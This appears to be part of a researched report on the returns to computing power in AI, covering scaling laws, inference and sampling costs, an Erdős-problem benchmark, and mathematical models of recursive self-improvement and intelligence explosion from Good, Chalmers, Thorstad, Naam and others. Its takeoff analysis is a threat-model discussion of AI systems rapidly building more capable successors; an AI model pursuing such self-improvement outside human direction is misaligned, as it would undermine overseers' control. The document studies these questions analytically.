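| Forecasting politics | Unknown, possibly with a floor | Unknown; nothing once at the floor | Conjectured; AI and top humans are about level in 2026 | Gather new data; influence the outcome |

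## What has more computing power bought AI systems so far?

Since 2010, AI developers have increased the computing power they use to train a leading model by far more than a million-fold, and they have measured many of the results. These measurements show how the performance of one kind of mind, the neural network, changes with more computing power. They mostly cover tasks with clear answers, so we can't use them to determine how steeply resource requirements rise for planning or persuasion.

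### Training with more compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Even an ideal model would have some loss, called the irreducible error, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token.

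Loss falls with training compute in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the compute, L∞ is the loss floor, A is a constant, and α is an exponent that researchers fit to training results. Multiplying the compute by k multiplies the loss above the floor by k^(−α), so halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. The textbook describes the law as a local pattern, not a theorem, because the exponent can differ from one range of compute to another.

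In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or just over a million times as much. In general, cutting the loss to one nth of its present value takes n^20 times the compute, so the compute needed grows polynomially but very steeply.

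Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor, however, so their exponent describes the whole loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, estimated a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of about 0.154 for the loss above it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published scaling laws, shows that the two results disagree less than they seem to. Nearly all fits without a floor give an exponent of about 0.05, as does one to the Chinchilla data. The paper also reports fits to the points in OpenAI's published chart for GPT-4, which give 0.067 without a floor and 0.12 with one.

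| Fit | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss | Effect of a million times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, whole loss | 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times | divides it by 2 |
| GPT-4, loss above the floor | 0.12 | about 320 times | divides it by 5 |
| Chinchilla, loss above the floor | 0.154 | about 90 times | divides it by 8 |

If the Chinchilla figures are right, a model with a loss of 2.0 is 0.31 above the lowest loss any model could reach. A million times the compute would cut that gap to 0.037. The typical probability the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) would rise from 13.5 per cent to 17.8 per cent, and the most any model could reach is 18.5 per cent. The extra compute would remove most of the avoidable loss, but only 0.31 of the original 2.0 was avoidable.

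A small reduction in loss can still reflect a large gain in ability. Most tokens in a text are easy to guess from grammar and context, and only a few depend on something like working out the next step of a proof. If a model improved only on those few, its average loss would barely change.

The exponents are also less certain than the table suggests, because nobody knows the floor. When the survey fitted a single curve to its own training runs, the exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on how high a floor it allowed. A two-term curve fitted better, with an exponent of about 0.21 at small scales and about 0.03 at larger ones. At 0.03, a million times the compute would remove only about a third of the remaining loss. But those runs were tiny by commercial standards, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than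 half its true size. The exponent also depends on how researchers count compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the part of the model that converts tokens to and from numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted the whole model.

Developers can still forecast well with scaling laws. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

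### Thinking for longer

Developers can also spend compute when a model answers a question, by letting it write out more reasoning first. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this cost recurs with every question, whereas a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over everything the model does.

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 with a chart on which accuracy rose in a nearly straight line as compute increased. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains that people misread such charts because the compute axis is logarithmic. A straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. If ten times as much thinking raises a score from 40 to 55 per cent, reaching 70 takes another tenfold increase.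 Ord found the same pattern when he plotted the scores of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics problems against the number of tokens it wrote.

Accuracy can't keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute forever, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy roughly followed this pattern and then levelled off. On easier tests, such as school-level word problems, it levelled off at under 10^16 operations per question. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, it kept rising well past that point.

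Too much thinking can even make a model less accurate. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two models 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and varied how long they could think. With 500 tokens they solved 28 and 25 per cent. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Both models had 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so we can probably infer little about the best systems from this peak. Some of those systems now work usefully on a single problem for more than a day.

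Much of the ability to use long reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking takes about 10,000 times as much of this training. If that relation continued, a million times as much training would match the gain from a thousand times as much thinking. Developers could afford such increases at first because they began with very little reinforcement learning, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that his estimate rests on limited data and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Both points seem right, but falling costs don't contradict Ord's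 estimate, which compares two uses of computing power at a single point in time.

### Trying again

A model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each independent attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 35 per cent after ten attempts and 1 per cent after 44. Every seven or so additional attempts halve that chance, so repeated attempts are very effective on any one such problem.

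Repeated attempts bring much worse returns across a whole benchmark than on a single problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this to the mixture of easy and hard problems. If the model's chance of solving each problem in one attempt is spread evenly from zero to one, the average share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). That is half after one attempt, 9 per cent after ten and 1 per cent after 99. The model soon solves the easy problems, and the ones left are those it hardly ever solves. Halving the unsolved share therefore takes about twice as many attempts.

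If more of the problems are very hard, the unsolved share falls roughly as k^(−α), where k is the number of attempts and α is below one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that halving the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. With an α of 0.3, that is about ten times as many, and a million times as many attempts would leave about a sixtieth of the original unsolved share. More attempts don't help with problems that the model never solves, just as they don't help with failures that all copies of a model share.

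A few attempts per problem can't show how many problems are of that kind. If a model fails ten times, its chance of success on each attempt might be 1 per cent, in which case a thousand attempts would almost certainly solve the problem, or it might be zero, in which case they would achieve nothing. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves a general version of this. Testing more problems with the same number of attempts each doesn't remove the uncertainty, so a forecast of what far more attempts would achieve depends partly on the curve the forecaster assumes.

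Repeated attempts also help only if someone can pick out the right answer, which is easy for proofs that software can check but hard for business plans.

### Sixty-eight open problems

More than 600 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős are still open. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, had chosen as especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports one attempt per problem by each of five models, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

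Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68 at a total cost of over $220,000. That is about 11 times the cost of the benchmark run, which solved two for about $20,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
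| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successes were cheap, and most of the money went on failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra made 172 further attempts on 56 of the other problems, between two and five on each, and solved none of them. The model solves a couple of problems every time and rarely or never solves a large number of others, so repeated attempts produce new solutions slowly. Three failures are weak evidence about any one problem, because even with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt, they would happen about half the time. Nobody has tried spending a million times the original budget, which would be $300 million on each problem.

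Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000 on average, since each attempt costs up to $300 and about 3 per cent succeed. That is modest for a result worth publishing in a leading journal. The additional money bought three more solutions at nearly $70,000 each, although some of it was spent re-solving the same problems. Their conclusion that "spending more finds more" is fair, but the attempts varied too much in budget and set-up to show how the number of solutions grows with spending.

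The costs include translating each argument into Lean, which can be harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. A model might therefore find a correct argument but use up its budget before finishing the Lean version.

The count also rose quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. We don't know what OpenAI spent, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more attempts.

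### The price of the best score

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. These estimates come from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which combined token prices with the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks. The paper illustrates how both trends can occur together with a hypothetical case in which the price of a fixed amount of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

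Even if prices fell only fivefold a year, something a million times too expensive would become affordable in about eight and a half years. No one knows whether the trend will last that long, and prices fell unevenly during the 20 months of data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of achieving scores in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price for the lowest range fell by a factor of 1.7.

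Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate progress from higher spending. Among the best models available for their price, GPQA scores improved about half as fast once they allowed for the cost of running each model. Among the seven models that set records, however, allowing for cost made no difference. Seven models are too few for much confidence, and models that cost more may also be newer and better in other ways. Higher spending explained much less of the improvement on competition mathematics and software repairs.

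### Exponential on which scale?

Whether a cost is exponential depends on how one measures the ability. Chess players use Elo ratings, which turn a difference of d points into an expected score (wins plus half of draws) of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In chess, a rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent. The blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that chess programs' ratings rose almost in a straight line for over 30 years, while both computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. It describes this as sharply diminishing returns.

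The Elo gain from doubling compute varies from program to program and tends to shrink as programs get stronger. If we assume 70 points per doubling for illustration, a program with more compute than an otherwise identical opponent would perform as follows.

| Compute advantage | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 230 | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 700 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% |
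| 1,000,000 times | 1,400 | 3,100 to 1 | 99.97% |

All three columns describe the same games, but they show the benefit of more compute on different scales. The compute needed grows exponentially with Elo, because every tenfold increase adds the same 230 points. It grows only polynomially with the odds, because every tenfold increase multiplies them by 3.8. Reaching odds of n to 1 therefore takes about n^1.7 times the compute, which is less steep than the school method of multiplication. Nearly all the gain in expected score comes from the first thousandfold increase in compute.

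Chess programs have improved linearly in Elo, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so it is equally true that they have improved exponentially. Ord discusses the general problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Even if everyone agreed on which of two AI systems was more intelligent, they would still need a way to measure how much more. The same progress can show increasing returns on one natural scale and diminishing returns on another, and Ord isn't sure there is always a fact about which scale is right.

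The choice of measure can greatly affect how large a gain in reliability looks. If each step of a job succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a job with 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the same job succeeds 90 per cent of the time. That gain is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it lets the system do jobs about ten times as long at the same success rate.

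METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete half the time, behaves somewhat like this. Ord points out that it could become infinite without the AI being as intelligent as a human. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI never failed at the kind of task METR tests, which is mostly routine professional work on a computer. The AI might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

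He makes a similar argument about unlimited compute. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Where a program can't check the answers, current methods might stop improving no matter how much compute they had. On that view, an AI could have far more than a million-fold advantage and still be worse than people at some important kinds of work. But this is a conjecture about current architectures and training, and developers may find better ones.

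Comparing AI with humans makes most sense in terms of the outcome people care about. In a contest, that is the chance of winning, and a modest Elo gain from each doubling of computing power adds up to near-certain victory. For a mathematician, it is the number of theorems proved, and the first results from the Erdős problems look much less favourable to simply spending more on computing power.

### More compute or better methods

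Some of the improvement in AI came from algorithms that need less compute to do the same thing. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps prices close to costs. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that the efficiency of running models rose about threefold a year. The estimate is fragile because it uses only models that were among the best for their price. When the researchers included all downloadable models, the yearly factor on the GPQA benchmark was 0.85, a slight decline.

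Estimates for training vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched the ability of earlier ones with less training compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls the method quite unreliable. For example, a fivefold reduction between two models released a month apart would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, if it continued for a year.

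*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much particular inventions contributed. Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the models. In small training runs of about 10^15 operations, all the inventions it tested together reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 8. For models the size of the largest in 2023, it estimates a total reduction by a factor of about 3,360 over roughly a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000. Both totals work out to a factor of between two and three a year. Most of the reduction came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, which processes many tokens at once. Most of the rest came from Hoffmann and colleagues' discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

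Most other improvements don't change the exponent of the scaling law, which sets its slope. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) cites research showing that most new designs and training methods lower the error but leave the exponent the same. The survey of scaling laws compared five methods for adjusting a model's parameters during training and found almost identical exponents at larger scales. An improvement of this kind has the same effect as buying enough chips to multiply the compute by a fixed factor, so it is a quantitative advantage, like greater speed or numbers, but it comes from research instead of spending on hardware.

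The Transformer was different because its advantage grew with compute. This is closer to the change of method that turns a hopeless problem into a manageable one. It also makes the contributions of compute and ideas hard to separate, since a developer with small machines would have gained little from the Transformer and might not have noticed how good it was.

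## Does improving AI get harder faster than AI gets better?

More computing power keeps making AI systems better, but each equal gain usually takes a larger increase than the last. If AI systems do the research that produces their successors, a more capable system also supplies more research effort. Progress speeds up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster.

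### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". This loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

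Good's premises don't show how large each improvement would be. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50 per cent better, the second designs one 25 per cent better than itself, the third designs one 12.5 per cent better, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than 2.4 times as capable as the first. In *New report*, his summary of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement comes from putting better minds to work on improving minds.

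In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed what he called the proportionality thesis, which says that whenever intelligence rises by some percentage, skill at designing intelligent systems rises by at least the same percentage. If that is true, the improvements don't shrink. A machine 10 per cent better than its designer can design one 10 per cent better than itself, and after 73 generations the result is about a thousand times as capable as the first machine.

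Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design ability relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer. It also isn't obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small.

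The objection about a single observation seems decisive, but it shows only that the thesis is unsupported, not that it is false. We still need a way to work out what would happen if the thesis were false.

### One model for the disagreement

Thorstad reproduces a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort required for one more unit of intelligence.

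To turn this into a model of self-improvement, let D(I) be the total effort needed to bring AI from nothing to level I. A small further step dI takes D′(I) × dI of effort, where D′ is the slope of D. If an AI at level I supplies I units of effort a year, it supplies I × dt in a short time dt. Setting these equal gives

dI/dt = I / D′(I).

When D = I^c, the slope is c × I^(c−1), so

dI/dt = I^(2−c) / c.

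The power of I on the right is the growth exponent, r, which here equals 2 − c. When r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and the solution reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord says he isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use such models expect them to fit for a while and then break down.

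The table starts with an AI at level 1, which supplies one unit of effort a year.

| Total effort D(I) | Kind of growth | Years to level 2 | Years to level 10 | Years to level 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √I (c = 0.5) | singularity after one year | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| I (c = 1) | exponential | 0.7 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| I^2 (c = 2) | linear | 2 | 18 | 1,998 |
| I^3 (c = 3) | square root of time | 4.5 | 149 | 1.5 million |
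| e^I | roughly logarithmic | 3 | 2,490 | about 10^431 |

Each doubling of I takes more effort than the last in every row, including the one with a singularity. *Why AI may not foom* explains where the threshold lies by sorting possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of an AI's software. Doublings come at a steady pace if each tier is about twice as hard as the one before, because the AI working on it is also twice as good. When D = I^c, each doubling is 2^c times as hard as the last, so the pace is steady if c is 1. Critics therefore have to show that each doubling is more than twice as hard as the last, not just that improvements get harder.

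In *The hard intelligence hypothesis*, DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that if intelligence is hard enough to increase, a fast takeoff is impossible by any route. DragonGod therefore asks anyone who expects AIs to build ever better successors very quickly to show a range of intelligence in which the rate of improvement rises more than proportionally with intelligence. In the model, this means r above 1. But r above 1 is a condition for growth faster than exponential, and a takeoff can be fast without it. With r exactly 1, an AI whose abilities doubled every month would be 4,096 times as capable after a year.

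### What a million-fold advantage buys

When D = e^I, each level takes e (about 2.7) times as much effort as the last. Multiplying the total effort by a million then adds about 14 levels, since ln(1,000,000) ≈ 14.

The same arithmetic can produce such fast early progress that someone who watched only the first day would probably conclude that an intelligence explosion was under way. Suppose an AI starts at level 1 and a million copies of it work on the problem with perfect teamwork. In the last row of the table, they reach level 10 in less than a day instead of 2,490 years, and pass level 16 within the first year. Level 24 then takes more than a thousand years.

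Resources can also grow for reasons outside the loop, as when companies buy more chips. If total effort and difficulty both grow exponentially, progress is linear. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at that rate AI would gain about 2.3 levels a year. A one-off million-fold increase would bring progress forward by six years but wouldn't change its pace after that.

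In a January 2018 post on Princeton CITP's blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten reaches a similar result by supposing that designing machines is like playing chess, where exponentially growing inputs have produced linear gains in Elo rating. He assumes that the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence at time T is roughly T × log T, which is barely more than linear. Felten grants that nobody knows whether machine design is like this, but he finds it very plausible and thinks that is enough to refute Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

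Felten's assumption is the last row of the table on a different scale. If we measure an AI by J = e^I instead of I, the equation for D = e^I becomes dJ/dt = ln J, which is Felten's. So "barely more than linear" and "roughly logarithmic" can describe the same events. The pace depends on how the effort an AI supplies compares with the effort its successor requires, and changing the scale doesn't affect that comparison.

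The chess analogy does depend on the scale used to measure ability, because Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning. If design ability followed the odds instead, and each doubling of compute were worth 70 Elo points, the rate of improvement would grow as about I^0.58, and intelligence would grow roughly as T^2.4. That is still slower than exponential, so Felten's doubt about Good would still hold, but progress would be faster than he estimated.

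He also warns against treating exponential growth as an explosion. He gives the example of a savings account that grows exponentially at 1 per cent a year without making him rich. Similarly, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement in computing hasn't fundamentally changed human existence. But that improvement mostly produced machines that people still had to find uses for, and a machine that can find its own uses may have a larger effect.

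### Naam's shrinking successors

In two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross, Naam argued that AI would improve itself slowly. Hertling replied to them in February 2014. Gwern quotes the first post, where Naam says that the difficulty of designing an intelligence might grow with the square of the level of intelligence aimed for. If so, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, which Naam says is "not escape velocity".

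The 70 per cent seems to come from a rule that an agent at level I can design one at level √I. The AI at level 2 would design one at 1.41, about 70 per cent of 2. But by this rule a team at level 1 could only have designed an AI at level 1, and in Naam's example that team has already built one at level 2.

His second post uses a consistent scale, on which an agent at level 1 can create one at level 2. Squared difficulty means that level 2 is four times as hard as level 1. If an agent's effort is proportional to its level I, its successor's level I′ satisfies (I′/2)^2 = I, which gives

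I′ = 2√I.

If the team is at level 1, the successive AIs are at levels 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching 4. The AI in Naam's example, at level 2, therefore designs a successor 41 per cent better than itself, not 30 per cent worse. The gains shrink with each generation, and an AI at level 4 can only design another at level 4.

Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, put several such rules into a spreadsheet, and Naam reports that almost any non-linear difficulty made the curve level off. This is right under his assumptions, but the ceiling depends heavily on how fast difficulty grows. If difficulty grows as I^c, the ceiling is 2^(c/(c−1)), which is about 2.8 for c = 3, 8 for c = 1.5, and 2,048 for c = 1.1. Exponential difficulty gives a ceiling of about 3.1, not much lower than the 4 for squared difficulty. In the table above, by contrast, squared and exponential difficulty produce very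 different growth over time, and neither has a ceiling.

The ceiling appears because each of Naam's agents designs its successor from scratch, with the same amount of time and the same resources. Suppose designing an AI at level I takes I^2 units of effort, and an AI at level I supplies 4 × I units per round. An AI at level 4 then supplies 16 units, which is only enough to design another level-4 AI.

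If designers keep their predecessors' work and need effort only for the difference, the rule becomes I′^2 = I^2 + 4 × I, and the levels are 2, 3.46, 5.09, 6.80 and 8.57. The levels keep rising, and the gain per round approaches two, which is the linear growth the earlier model gives for c = 2. Extra time also removes the ceiling. The AI at level 4 could design one at level 8 from scratch in four rounds, or four copies could do it in one if their efforts added up perfectly.

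Real AI development is somewhere in between. A company often trains a new model from scratch and has to pay for that computation again, but its researchers keep the methods they learned from building the old one. A theoretical model of self-improvement should at least account for this retained knowledge.

Gwern makes a simpler objection to the 70 per cent figure, which is that an AI could easily produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. Gwern also points out that the ceiling disappears if the agent can obtain more computing power, since steep difficulty then means only that each doubling of intelligence requires more computation than the last. Predictions of a Singularity also never depended on improvement continuing forever, because the consequences would be enormous even if it stopped well above the human level. Even Naam's ceiling of 4 is four times the design ability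 of the whole team that built the first AI.

These replies show that Naam's ceiling comes only from his assumptions, but they don't show that an intelligence explosion would happen. Copying prevents decline but doesn't improve the AI, and an AI that keeps needing more computers must have a way to get them. Even without a ceiling, if difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, growth is only linear unless the supply of computers grows too.

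### Evidence from other kinds of research

Thorstad's main evidence for a slowdown comes from past human research. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily fooled fish are caught first and the rest take longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending yielded more than 40 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking.

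Thorstad's other example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. He takes this as evidence that self-improving AI would also slow down.

The example can support the opposite conclusion. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, while the research effort required grew only 18-fold. Humans had to hire more researchers because their chips couldn't do the research. If computers had been doing it, and their effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, the supply of effort would have grown far more than required. In terms of D(I), total effort grew as roughly the fifth root of the transistor count, so c was about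 0.2, well inside the range that gives a singularity.

This calculation makes an intelligence explosion look more likely than it should, because transistors don't do research and chip-making needs factories as well as ideas. Thorstad notes that a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars and that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The past value of c is therefore weak evidence about the next three million-fold improvement. But ideas can get harder to find without self-improvement slowing down. In the case of Moore's law, ideas clearly did get harder to find, but AI labour, had it existed, might still have kept self-improvement from slowing. Drug discovery isn't a direct test of whether self-improvement slows down, because the drugs it produces don't do research.

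Thorstad adds that one step nobody can speed up may hold back the rest of the process, as in Amdahl's law. Mining, building factories and generating power all take time, and he finds it implausible that they could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance improved linearly.

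If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, he adds, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as the best chips went from 3,500 transistors to 114 billion. He finds this hard to believe, as most people would. But as with Elo, a linear gain on one scale can be exponential on another. Also, none of the five tasks measures how much better a system becomes at AI research, which is what matters for the loop.

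Bostrom expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, to be low for a while. Once researchers had a working emulation of one human brain, for example, they could make it faster by simplifying its neurons, or emulate other people's brains. An AI trained on a small database could learn much more from a whole library. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but thinks Bostrom infers too much from them. The first improvements to a new technology often come quickly, and Bostrom himself concedes that work on improving emulations may soon bring diminishing returns.

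In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 paper that fitted a similar curve to world population and found that population would become infinite in 2026. The curve had matched past data well, and population kept growing quickly for a time, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

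Thorstad and Felten both think the burden of proof is on people who predict an explosion. This is reasonable for growth that must continue through many orders of magnitude, because it can end wherever D steepens. It is less reasonable as an argument that progress will be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. He considers both too slow for an explosion, but a thousandfold gain in 20 years would be more than enough for AI to outpace humans if the scale measured anything important.

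### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for research that gets harder as it goes on. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 as part of what is now called semi-endogenous growth theory:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers produce half the percentage growth once technology is four times as advanced.

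Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises. It stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, so if the number of researchers grows at n per cent a year, technology's growth rate settles at (λ/β) × n per cent. On this theory, long-run technological progress needs a growing supply of researchers.

AI can provide that supply. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then L = C × A, where C is the computing power available to run them, and the equation becomes

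dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

The growth exponent r is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. If λ is 1, β plays the same role as c in the D(I) model.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15 per cent, so each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take 7.7 years in total. If λ is instead 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the first outcome a "software singularity" and the second a "software fizzle". He expects even a software singularity to turn into a fizzle eventually, as returns get worse.

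The condition is surprisingly mild, because progress can accelerate even if researchers get in one another's way and ideas get harder to find. But the equation also relies on assumptions that favour AI: that AI labour is the only labour, that computing power stays fixed, and that more researchers can make progress without more of anything else. The likely values of λ and β, and how far labour can replace computing power for experiments, have to be measured.

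Ord points out that the model describes a "labour explosion", in which AI becomes more efficient without becoming more intelligent, producing more and more researchers of the same quality. The advantage is therefore purely quantitative. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mixture of efficiency and intelligence.

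As Ord explains on the Effective Altruism Forum, the equation's diminishing returns are the same at every scale, so they can slow progress but never stop it. If progress does stop, the cause must be something outside the equation, such as physical limits or systems growing too complex to improve.

### Why the length of each round matters

In the growth equation, all faster-than-exponential growth leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this results from making the rate of improvement a power of A. If the rate is instead A × log A, capability grows as an exponential of an exponential, which eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher's output rose slightly as the total number grew. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred this form because he found it hard to see how we could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world".

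The more important result follows from improvement happening in rounds. A better AI doesn't help design its successor until someone has trained, tested and deployed it. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time".

Suppose each round of improvement adds the square of an AI's current capability. Starting at 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If improvement were continuous, the same rule would give a singularity, meaning that capability would become infinite in a finite time. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a day, capability stays finite at any given date, even if rounds get shorter, because the AI can only have completed finitely many of them.

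AI can improve infinitely in a finite time only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and then take over the research that makes them faster. Their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years, when computers in the model become infinitely fast.

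The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speeds don't have to double each time for the total time to stay finite. If the nth generation of machines is n^2 times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9, and so on, and together they last only 1.64 times as long as the first round. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on, and the total grows without limit, but so slowly that it takes about 12,000 rounds to pass ten times the length of the first.

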